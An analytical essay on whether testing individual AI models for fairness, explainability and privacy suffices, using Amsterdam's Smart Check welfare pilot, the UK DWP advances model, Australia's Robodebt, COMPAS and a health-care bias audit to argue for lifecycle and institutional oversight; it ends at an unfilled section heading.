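# Institutional and lifecycle oversight of AI systems: whether testing individual models is enough, and what bioethics and other fields offer

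## What do tests of a model's fairness, explainability and privacy show?

Organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan and which welfare applications to examine more closely. AI ethics, the field that studies whether such uses are acceptable, has concentrated on the trained program. Researchers ask whether it treats groups of people fairly, whether anyone can explain its output, and whether it reveals private information. They favour these properties partly because mathematics can express them. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, observed that mathematical methods of this kind cover only the few ethical principles that are easy to measure, and that they connect poorly with an organisation's wider decisions.

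A growing number of bioethicists, engineers and policy researchers want to add lifecycle and institutional oversight to these tests. Lifecycle oversight means checking an AI system at every stage, from the first proposal through use and updating to withdrawal. Institutional oversight means giving this job to a body with a lasting duty, access to information and power to act. Whether either is needed depends on how much the tests can show by themselves.

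### Model, system and institution

A *model* is the trained program that turns inputs into scores, text or actions. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a review of academic and regulatory definitions, defines a model as its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that combines them. An *AI system* adds an interface to the outside world and the configuration that connects the parts, so filters, stored instructions and databases belong to the system. For oversight, it helps to also count the staff who read the output and the procedure it feeds as part of the system, because a risk score causes harm only when someone acts on it.

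The distinction can decide who is at fault. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application named AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because components they had built around the model had elicited the output. The European Union's AI Act also separates a system's "provider", roughly the organisation that builds it, from its "deployer", roughly the organisation that uses it on or for people. One organisation can be both. Institutions that might oversee a system include the deployer itself, regulators, hospital boards and research ethics committees, which have standing rules and staff who remain after the project team has moved on.

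### The life of a benefits tool

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide a system's life into a building phase and a use phase. Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024), in *Fair by design*, divide it into project design, model development and system deployment, with four stages in each. They stress that teams return to earlier stages, since a large update can reopen the question of what the tool is for.

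Smart Check, a tool the city of Amsterdam built to screen welfare applications, went through the whole process. The main accounts are *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an investigation by the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports, and *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms.

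Under the old procedure, a caseworker decided which applications to pass to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. The city proposed to carry out fewer investigations, have a higher share of them end in rejection, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It assessed the likely effects on data protection and human rights. Its data came from past investigations. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had been flagging only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

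The trained model computed a risk score from 15 pieces of information on matters such as housing, income and earlier benefits, but not gender or nationality. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. This threshold is part of the system, not the model, so moving it changes who is investigated without changing the model. To test the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff re-investigate the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants.

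The model was released in mid-2023 as a pilot on live applications. One employee checked whether a flagged application merited investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

Updating is easier to see in a tool that has been in use for longer. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model since May 2022 to flag suspicious requests for advances on Universal Credit, a state benefit, according to the National Audit Office (NAO) report *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. DWP retrains the model when its performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities between groups, according to the department's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

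Amsterdam withdrew Smart Check after the pilot, and the register gives September 2023 as its end date. Withdrawing a system requires someone with the authority to order it and another procedure to use instead. Amsterdam still had its caseworkers to fall back on. DWP used to require every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before receiving an advance. That procedure would be hard to restore for 1.4 million advances a year.

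### Counting right and wrong flags

Suppose a city receives 1,000 applications, and an investigation would find a problem in 100 of them. This 10% share is the *base rate*. A model flags 150 applications, which are called "positive" whether or not they contain a problem.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a problem | 60 true positives (TP) | 40 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
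| Has no problem | 90 false positives (FP) | 810 true negatives (TN) | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The model correctly classifies 870 applications, an accuracy of 87%. A model that never flagged anyone would reach 90%. Accuracy is a poor guide when the condition is rare, so testers use other ratios. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021) lists thirteen rates that follow from the same four counts.

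A fairness test splits the table by group and compares the ratios. Say half the applicants live in the north of the city and half in the south, and 80 of the problem applications come from the north and 20 from the south. The model flags 48 of those 80 and 12 of those 20. It also wrongly flags 42 northerners and 48 southerners.

| Measure | Formula | Everyone | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
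| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / all applicants | 15% | 18% | 12% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 60% | 47% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 40% | 53% | 20% |

The false positive rate is the chance that an applicant with nothing wrong is flagged. The false discovery rate is the chance that a flag is mistaken, and the positive predictive value is the chance that it is correct, so the last two add up to 100%.

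By the false positive rate this model is perfectly even-handed. Yet a flag on a northerner is right more than half the time, and a flag on a southerner is right one time in five. The cause is the base rate, 16% in the north and 4% in the south. If b is the base rate, TPR the share of problem applications that the model catches (60% in both places) and FPR the false positive rate, then

positive predictive value = (b × TPR) / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR).

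If a model has the same true and false positive rates for two groups with different base rates, its positive predictive value must differ between them, unless it makes no false flags or no true ones. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) reports the general finding, which the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017, that equal predictive values and equal error rates are incompatible when base rates differ.

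Because of this arithmetic, both sides could be right about the numbers in the field's best-known dispute, over COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Kaas and colleagues recount how the news organisation ProPublica called COMPAS discriminatory because it wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Defenders replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

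Amsterdam's first model also appeared biased against different groups depending on the measure. Lighthouse Reports found that it flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones, with false positive rates of 44% and 26%. But 33% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants were mistaken, compared with 40% of its flags on Dutch applicants (the false discovery rate). The city chose a different measure, the share of everyone in a group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

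No formula can determine that choice. The philosopher Robert Long argues in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) that equal false positive rates do not indicate anything about fairness. One reason to agree is that a group's rate can be higher merely because more of its members have borderline records, even when the same threshold applies to everyone. But an applicant who has done nothing wrong may reasonably care about little besides the false positive rate. The researcher Hilde Weerts says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that numbers alone cannot settle whether a distinction is justified.

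A fairness test can find a disparity and measure its size. In its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP compared groups on the share of applicants flagged and the share of flags that a human decision-maker upheld (the positive predictive value). The model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and decision-makers upheld the flags about equally often (a ratio of 0.97). Applicants aged 55 to 65 were flagged 2.8 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but decision-makers upheld their flags only 0.58 times as often. DWP judged concerns about discrimination to be minimal, kept the model running and promised to retrain it.

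IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that DWP assured a British watchdog for EU citizens' rights that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. The two findings are compatible, since other inputs can stand in for a characteristic the developer left out.

Such tests depend on the data available to the tester. Age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP could examine, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions. The "true" answer in each table is also a human judgment. If caseworkers wrongly suspect one group more than another, their errors become part of the base rate, and a model that reproduces them can look accurate.

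### What a test of an explanation shows

Some models are designed to be readable. Amsterdam chose one such type, the explainable boosting machine, which calculates a score by adding up separate contributions from the inputs. Staff can see from the calculation itself how much an applicant's housing situation, for example, raised the score.

Many larger models combine their inputs in ways that people can't read directly from the model, so analysts add an explanation afterwards. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, fit a simple, readable model to the larger model's behaviour around a single case and report which inputs mattered most. These explanations can be convincing but wrong, so researchers distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects what the model did. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*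 (2026) notes that some explanation methods gave the same output after researchers had replaced a model's trained weights with random numbers, so their explanations did not reflect what the model had learned.

Explainability tests mostly measure faithfulness. One common procedure, surveyed with others in *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), deletes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead has an observer look at the model's answer, with or without the explanation, and predict how the model will respond to a slightly different case. A faithful explanation should improve the predictions. For example, if an explanation gives income as the reason a benefits tool flagged someone, a caseworker should be able to predict how the score will change when the income figure changes.

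*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares three criteria and shows that no two of them always rank explanations in the same order. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) attributes such disagreement to the use of proxies, each with its own assumptions, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Tests that delete part of the input can also mislead. An application form with the income field blanked out may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's response to it is weak evidence of how it handles ordinary forms. For this reason, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful only if the model has also trained on the kind of altered input that the test uses.

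Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a faithful explanation of a reliable model describes the model and does not settle how the world works. They have scientific models in mind, but the point also applies to models that score applicants. If a recent change of address raises an applicant's score, it does not follow that moving house causes people to file faulty applications.

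### What a privacy test shows

The standard privacy test is a simulated attack. In *membership inference*, a tester takes a person's record and tries to work out from the model's behaviour whether that record was in the training data. For a model trained on past fraud investigations, a correct answer would reveal that the person had been investigated.

*Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) explains the usual score, which is the share of training-data members that the attack identifies at a very low false positive rate. Suppose that one person in ten in the relevant population is in the training data, and that the attack identifies 10% of members with a false positive rate of 1%. By the arithmetic used for the benefits table, only about 53% of its hits are correct, so anyone it identifies can plausibly deny being in the data.

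Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, require an attack to reach at least 95% precision under the same one-in-ten assumption, and to work with reasonable resources on a model good enough for real use. They review the most influential attacks on classification models and conclude that these pose weak threats in realistic conditions and that relying on them overstates the risk. Their review does not cover models that generate text, and in any model a few unusual records may remain exposed even when the average record is safe.

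A stronger assurance comes from *differential privacy*, which adds random noise during training so that any one person's record has little influence on the result. According to *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026), the attack's true positive rate can then be at most e^ε × FPR + δ, where FPR is the false positive rate and smaller values of ε and δ mean more protection. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker who accepts a 1% false positive rate can identify no more than 2.7% of members. Auditors also use this limit to test software, since an attack that exceeds it shows that the software does not deliver its promised guarantee. The noise makes the model less accurate because it also obscures patterns in the data.

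All this concerns what leaks out of the model. Whether the city should collect housing and income data at all, and which employees can see it, are questions about the system and the institution.

### What the tests are good for

Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam did test its model in a trial run and found, before any applicant had been harmed, that it was 30% more likely to wrongly select people without Dutch citizenship than people with it.

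The tests also let Amsterdam compare its model with its own caseworkers, whose errors followed a different pattern, as they wrongly investigated women more often than men. Outsiders can repeat the work too. Lighthouse Reports designed its own tests, and the city ran them on records that European data protection law kept from the journalists, though the city failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly. Once an agency has outcomes by group, a fairness test takes little more than arithmetic. The effort needed for privacy tests varies more, because the strongest attacks require the tester to train several additional models.

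In *AI Ethics 2.0*, the bioethicists Liao and Blumenthal-Barby propose moving from judging models once to overseeing systems continuously. The questions are whether this is needed and how to do it.

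## What can still go wrong when a model has been tested and corrected?

Amsterdam tested Smart Check, its welfare model, found a bias and corrected it, but still had to abandon the model after a three-month pilot. Smart Check is a good case for judging how far testing can go because the common complaint that nobody checked for problems does not apply.

### Smart Check from plan to pilot

Amsterdam began designing the tool in 2019, the year the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. Amsterdam meant to learn from this, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which reconstructs the project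 from interviews with officials and critics. Officials projected that the model would keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The data scientists trained their readable, 15-input model on 3,400 past investigations. They left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. Its members persuaded the city to use fewer inputs, then stopped taking part after six months. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and should end.

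That objection also pointed to a technical weakness, because problem cases were far more common in the training data than among the applicants the model would screen. A model learns from its data both what problems look like and how common they are. If it trains mostly on problem cases, it will tend to score ordinary applicants too high, and a threshold that looks sensible on the training data will flag too many of them.

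The city judged fairness by the share of each group wrongly flagged. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it thought measured the efficiency of the flags more than the burden on vulnerable groups. In the first results, from May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, in addition to the 30% gap between applicants without and with Dutch citizenship.

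The team responded by *reweighting* the training data, making some cases count for more than others during training. According to Lighthouse Reports, the team gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less among the cases worth investigating, and did the reverse among the cases with nothing to investigate. This weakens the link in the data between a non-Western nationality and a problem application, so the model is less likely to raise the score for inputs that tend to go with nationality. On the test data, the model now wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

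The difference in false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened substantially. Full-time parents, whom the first model had already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared even worse by comparison. The city later explained that its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials in a letter that a model balanced for migrants in general might still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Weerts raised a related worry about such corrections, telling Cursor that there are "a billion ways" to select men and women equally, many of which may have little to do with the reasons for wanting equality.

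From June to August 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. The bias also returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

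Lighthouse Reports thinks the model flagged too many applicants because its threshold was too low, which the city could have fixed by raising it. Nobody has a good explanation for the reversed bias. Chance may account for some of it. The pilot covered 1,600 applications. If the model wrongly flagged one applicant in ten, and half the applicants were women, a 22% gap would mean roughly 88 women against 72 men, a difference that can easily arise by chance. The pilot was too small to settle the matter, and Paul de Koning, who managed it, conceded that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He wanted about 12 more months of testing.

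Accounts of the pilot disagree on whether the city could compare the model with caseworkers. According to the Pulitzer Center's article, a human reviewed the same applications alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse is right, the city gave up its best way to tell whether the model was biased or the batch of applicants was unusual.

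In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the project. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, considers this an evasion, because returning to the old process is also a choice with biased results.

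The Amsterdam pilot tested the whole system on live cases and caught a problem that earlier tests on old applications had missed, so testing did not fail there. It also mattered that an official with the authority to stop the project saw the results and had to answer for them to an elected council.

### Deriving the trade-off from the city's figures

Lighthouse Reports published enough about the first model to show why fairness measures gave conflicting results. The first four rows below are published figures, and the last two are derived from them.

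| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate (flags that are wrong) | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive rate (people without a problem who are flagged) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Base rate (people with a problem) | 59.7% | 47.0% |
| True positive rate (people with a problem who are flagged) | 59.2% | 44.4% |

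The model wrongly flagged 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants. These people were 43.88% of the non-Dutch applicants with no problem, which is the false positive rate. So applicants with no problem make up 17.68 / 43.88 = 40.3% of the group, and the base rate, the share with a problem, is 59.7%. The same division for the Dutch gives 13.70 / 25.86 = 53.0% with no problem and a base rate of 47.0%. The true positive rate for non-Dutch applicants is the share flagged minus the share wrongly flagged (53.04 − 17.68 = 35.36), divided by the base rate.

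These base rates are close to the share of problem cases in the training data and far above the 7% that caseworkers flagged. The figures therefore seem to describe a pool with a much higher share of problem cases than ordinary applications have. If only 7% of live applicants had a problem and the model kept the error rates it had for Dutch applicants, it would flag 27% of all applicants, and only about 11% of its flags would be right, down from 60%. The real pilot did better than that, but a mismatch between training data and real life pushes results in this direction.

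Solving the earlier formula for the false positive rate, with b again as the base rate and PPV as the positive predictive value, gives

FPR = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

For non-Dutch applicants this is 1.482 × 0.500 × 0.592 = 43.9%, and for Dutch applicants 0.888 × 0.656 × 0.444 = 25.9%, as published.

The formula also shows where the gap comes from. Non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong were 1.70 times as likely to be flagged as Dutch applicants with nothing wrong. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.67. The model also caught a larger share of the non-Dutch problem cases, which contributes a factor of 1.33, but its flags on non-Dutch applicants were more often right, which contributes a factor of 0.76, so these two effects nearly cancel. The city's own measure put the disparity at only 1.29 because it divides by everyone in the group, including the people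 who really had a problem.

Chouldechova (2016) derived this form of the equation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* while studying COMPAS. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The false positive rate was 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants, and the tool missed 28% of black reoffenders and 48% of white ones. These rates give positive predictive values of about 62% and 59%, nearly equal, as the tool's defenders had argued. The gap in false positive rates persisted among defendants with similar criminal records.

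### What the theorem rules out and what it leaves open

The theorem behind these figures is that the positive predictive value, the false positive rate and the true positive rate cannot all be equal across two groups. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) gives the only two exceptions, which are when the model predicts perfectly and when the groups have equal base rates. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores, independently of Chouldechova, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

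Any two of the three measures can be equal across groups. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that true positive rates and predictive values can both be equal if false positive rates differ. With Amsterdam's base rates, non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong would then be flagged 1.67 times as often as Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong.

Under the theorem, the gaps cannot all close completely at the same time, but they can all shrink. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far when it writes that reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another. Suppose Amsterdam had a much better model that caught 95% of problem cases in both groups and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest. With the same base rates, the gap in false positive rate would fall from 18 points to zero, the gap in false discovery rate from 6 points to about 2, and the gap in the share flagged from 18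 points to 11.

Correcting a model for unfairness can leave its total unfairness unchanged, or even increase it, if the correction doesn't improve the predictions. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) shows this for models that are calibrated overall, meaning that of all the people with a score of 30%, about 30% turn out to have the condition. For these models, a weighted sum of the unfairness measures equals the model's mean squared error multiplied by a figure for how unevenly the groups are spread across the two outcomes. A correction that leaves accuracy unchanged can therefore only move unfairness from one measure to another, while one that reduces accuracy increases the total and one that improves accuracy lowers it. In the paper's experiments on benchmark data, many fairness interventions mostly moved unfairness between measures. The total can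 also be small when there are two large biases, because biases in opposite directions offset each other in the sum. The result does not apply directly to Smart Check, which was not well calibrated.

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when an organisation accepts small differences between groups instead of demanding exact equality. In theory and in experiments with five real datasets, they found large sets of models that nearly equalised all three measures, even with moderately different base rates. This often became easier when the organisation could select only a limited number of people. An agency that can carry out only 100 investigations a month may therefore have more fair options than the impossibility theorem suggests, but somebody still has to decide what difference is small enough.

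*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that whenever two groups' data differ at all, a model can pass every criterion on a finite checklist and still fail another. The largest possible remaining violation shrinks as well-chosen criteria are added, but in the worst case it never reaches zero. I would not read too much into this, because the failed criterion may be one that nobody has reason to care about.

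The case of parenthood in Amsterdam was different, because the city had left it off its list and a wrongful investigation can delay money that a family needs.

### Robodebt: a formula that needed no model

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which recovered supposed overpayments from welfare recipients, caused harm without using a trained model. The Department of Human Services divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 to estimate their income for each fortnight. If the estimate differed from what the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt, according to Information Age, an Australian technology publication.

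Income averaging works only for people with steady earnings. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses the job, and claims benefits from January to June while correctly reporting no income. Averaging spreads the wages over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. The person then appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and the government wrongly bills them for a debt.

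The tests from AI ethics would have had little to examine. The formula was explainable, since anyone can follow a division by 26, and there was no training data to leak. A comparison with people's payslips would have exposed the errors, but officials did not need one to know that something was wrong. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal members struck down the use of income averaging in many cases while the scheme continued.

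The government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, in August 2022. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, summarises its findings. The scheme produced inaccurate results and breached the income calculation rules of the Social Security Act. It faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019. Commissioner Catherine Holmes found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

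Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices, while The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* reports that the scheme affected more than 440,000. The government had promoted Robodebt as a way to recover A$1.7 billion. It has since cancelled and refunded A$1.76 billion in debts, and a September 2025 settlement added A$475 million in compensation, bringing total redress to about A$2.4 billion. The inquiry linked the scheme to at least three known suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*.

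Australia's Robodebt scheme suggests that having oversight institutions is not enough. The country already had an ombudsman, an information commissioner, an office coordinating government legal services and an appeals tribunal, but the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that none of them hindered the scheme. Some of its 57 recommendations suggest why, including a legal duty on departments to help the ombudsman's investigations and a stronger power for the ombudsman to obtain information. The commission also asked the government to open its algorithms to independent experts, and to consider creating a body to monitor and audit automated decisions for both their technical workings and their effects on people.

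### When the people checking the output make the mistakes

Organisations often respond to worries about a model's errors by having a person check its output. Under Amsterdam's procedure, three employees handled a flagged case before a decision was made. The municipality also trained them and wrote work instructions to counter *automation bias*, the tendency to trust an automated system's output too readily.

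Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured how strong this tendency can be. They asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The setting was artificial, but accuracy when the suggestion is wrong is what matters for a safeguard, since a reviewer adds safety only by catching the model's mistakes.

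People who work with an AI tool may also lose skills they need for the job. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced a tool for spotting adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. It compared examinations that doctors carried out without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex.

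The study was observational, so something else that changed at the same time could be responsible. Its 19 doctors were all highly experienced, so it does not show how trainees would fare. If the effect is real, a test of the model could not have detected it, because it appeared in examinations where the model was switched off. A hospital that turns off a faulty tool may also find that its staff perform worse than they did before the tool arrived.

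Even an alert and skilled doctor may have incentives to accept an AI tool's output when their own judgment is better. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), a critique in the medical journal *The BMJ*, describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid and sees a harmless cyst that an AI tool marks as highly suspicious. Accepting the output could lead to unnecessary care, but rejecting it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and risking legal liability if the tool turns out to be right.

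American and European regulators and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review AI outputs. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that this assumes busy clinicians can both care for patients and reliably catch errors made by systems whose workings they cannot see, and that it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Their argument is strongest for tools that produce many outputs for clinicians to review quickly, such as sepsis alerts. It is weaker when the reviewer has time and independent evidence, as when an investigator has an applicant's bank statements. Human review can work, but deployers need to measure whether it does.

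### An audit that found the fault and a repair

Testing a single model can also achieve a great deal. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It found that black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. At the score that led to automatic selection for the programme, black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses.

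The cause was the developer's choice to train the model to predict the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for medical need. American health care spends less on black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because black patients have less access to care, so the model scored them as healthier than they were. It predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so it would have passed a fairness test that used the developer's chosen outcome.

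The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They contacted the developer, which confirmed the result on its own national data and worked with them on a fix. Training the model to predict a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%. The audit required access to the model's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records, which outsiders can rarely get for a commercial product.

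## Is there a sound argument that AI ethics needs institutions as well as good models?

Researchers found the fault in the American health-care model, and its developer helped repair it, without any standing body supervising them. So an argument for institutions has to show more than that models can go wrong. Liao and Blumenthal-Barby offered such an argument in their July 2026 *American Journal of Bioethics* editorial on "AI Ethics 2.0".

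### The editorial and the summit behind it

Their subject is frontier AI, meaning systems built on the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Many of these systems are *agents*, which plan and carry out a task in several steps, use other software and remember earlier interactions. Oxford University Hospitals is piloting such a system for meetings where specialists discuss a cancer patient's treatment. One agent summarises the patient's records, another determines the cancer's stage, and a third drafts a treatment plan for the specialists to review.

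Liao and Blumenthal-Barby name four features that make such systems hard to govern with a single check. *Dynamism* means the risk changes after release, as developers update the system and its behaviour drifts. *Autonomy* means the system takes longer chains of actions with less supervision, so small error rates add up. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it completes a 20-step task without a mistake only 36% of the time.

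*Interaction* means that several systems can together cause harm that none would cause alone. For example, one agent might fill cancelled appointments within seconds while another rebooks patients who miss a phone call. Each is useful, but together they could keep pushing the hardest-to-reach patients to the back of the queue. *Context-dependence* means that the same system can be safe in one place and unsafe in another. For example, if a model that flags problem benefits applications moves to a city where such applications are rarer, a larger share of its flags will be wrong.

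Amsterdam's Smart Check was a simple model with no autonomy, but it still behaved differently on live applicants. The argument from context-dependence therefore applies to simple tools as well as frontier AI, though agents make it more pressing.

The editorial proposes four steps for health care. Hospitals should set up standing bodies with ethical, clinical and technical expertise and the authority to approve, restrict, suspend or withdraw a system. They should keep monitoring systems after approval, plan for incidents before a system goes live, and let clinicians report failures without professional penalty. Professional associations should require their members to show that they understand the limits of the AI they use. Hospitals should treat buying a system as an ethical decision, with contracts that give them audit rights, require vendors to report incidents and specify who is liable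 for what.

Liao and Blumenthal-Barby add that hospitals already govern AI whenever they approve a pilot or let clinicians use a tool without supervision. That is true, but it doesn't show that a dedicated body would make these decisions better.

The proposals follow a summit that New York University (NYU) and KAIST, a South Korean university, held on 6 and 7 February 2026. According to KAIST (2026), it brought together 60 people from universities, civil society and industry, including staff of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Three working groups, which had begun their discussions in December, debated and voted on recommendations. They considered three American models for an oversight body: the Food and Drug Administration, the Federal Aviation Administration, and the institutional review boards that approve research on people. KAIST's *NYU - KAIST AI Summit on Frontier AI Governance*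 (2026) records agreement on strong professional standards, shared responsibility, accountability and the importance of human rights. Few people would object to these principles, but they don't specify what an oversight body should be able to do.

In *Reflections from the KAIST–NYU AI Governance Summit*, Ryanna recalls a keynote speaker who objected to the word "frontier" because it makes competition between developers seem natural. Participants also discussed how the European Union's AI Act and South Korea's Basic Act classify systems one by one, so they can miss serious harm that several lower-risk systems cause together. Someone compared this to early environmental law, which dealt with individual sources of pollution and missed the cumulative damage.

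Responsibility can be hard to assign even when the technology is simple. Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by dividing their annual income by 26, and it still took a Royal Commission to establish who had done what. NYU's *Governance is a Grind* (2026) therefore overstates the contrast between frontier AI and earlier technologies, for which responsibility was supposedly easy to assign.

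### The argument step by step

The editorial moves quickly from the four features to the need for institutions. Spelled out, the argument begins like this:

1. What a system does to people depends on facts that the model does not fix, such as the threshold, the local base rate, the staff who read the output and the procedure it feeds.
2. Those facts change while the system is in use.
3. Reasonable people rank the criteria for a good system differently, and no calculation can settle the ranking, so somebody has to choose.
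4. Therefore, one test of the model is not enough.

The Amsterdam pilot is good evidence that results depend on more than the model, and an old result can mislead once the base rate has changed. The claim about disagreement needs more defence, because a technical expert might hope to settle the disagreement by finding the correct fairness measure. The fairness theorem rules out satisfying every measure at once when base rates differ. Wong's *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* adds that competing measures serve different people's interests. In the dispute over COMPAS, the American reoffending tool, judges want to know how often a high score is correct, while defendants who will not reoffend care about their chance of being wrongly labelled. Making a tool fairer by one measure may also mean releasing more people who go on to commit violent crimes. Wong concludes that choosing a measure is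 a political question.

Some choices come before any measurement of fairness. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that even if journalists had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, people could still object to a state that detains defendants for crimes they have not committed. He regards fairness measures as, at best, signs that something may be wrong with the whole decision process.

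The argument so far is sound, but it doesn't establish the need for a standing body. An organisation could accept it and simply retest its system every month. To justify a standing body, the argument needs the further premise that, for as long as a system is in use, someone must have the information to notice problems, a duty to look for them and the power to act on them, and that no cheaper arrangement reliably provides all three.

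### Could software, courts or markets do the job?

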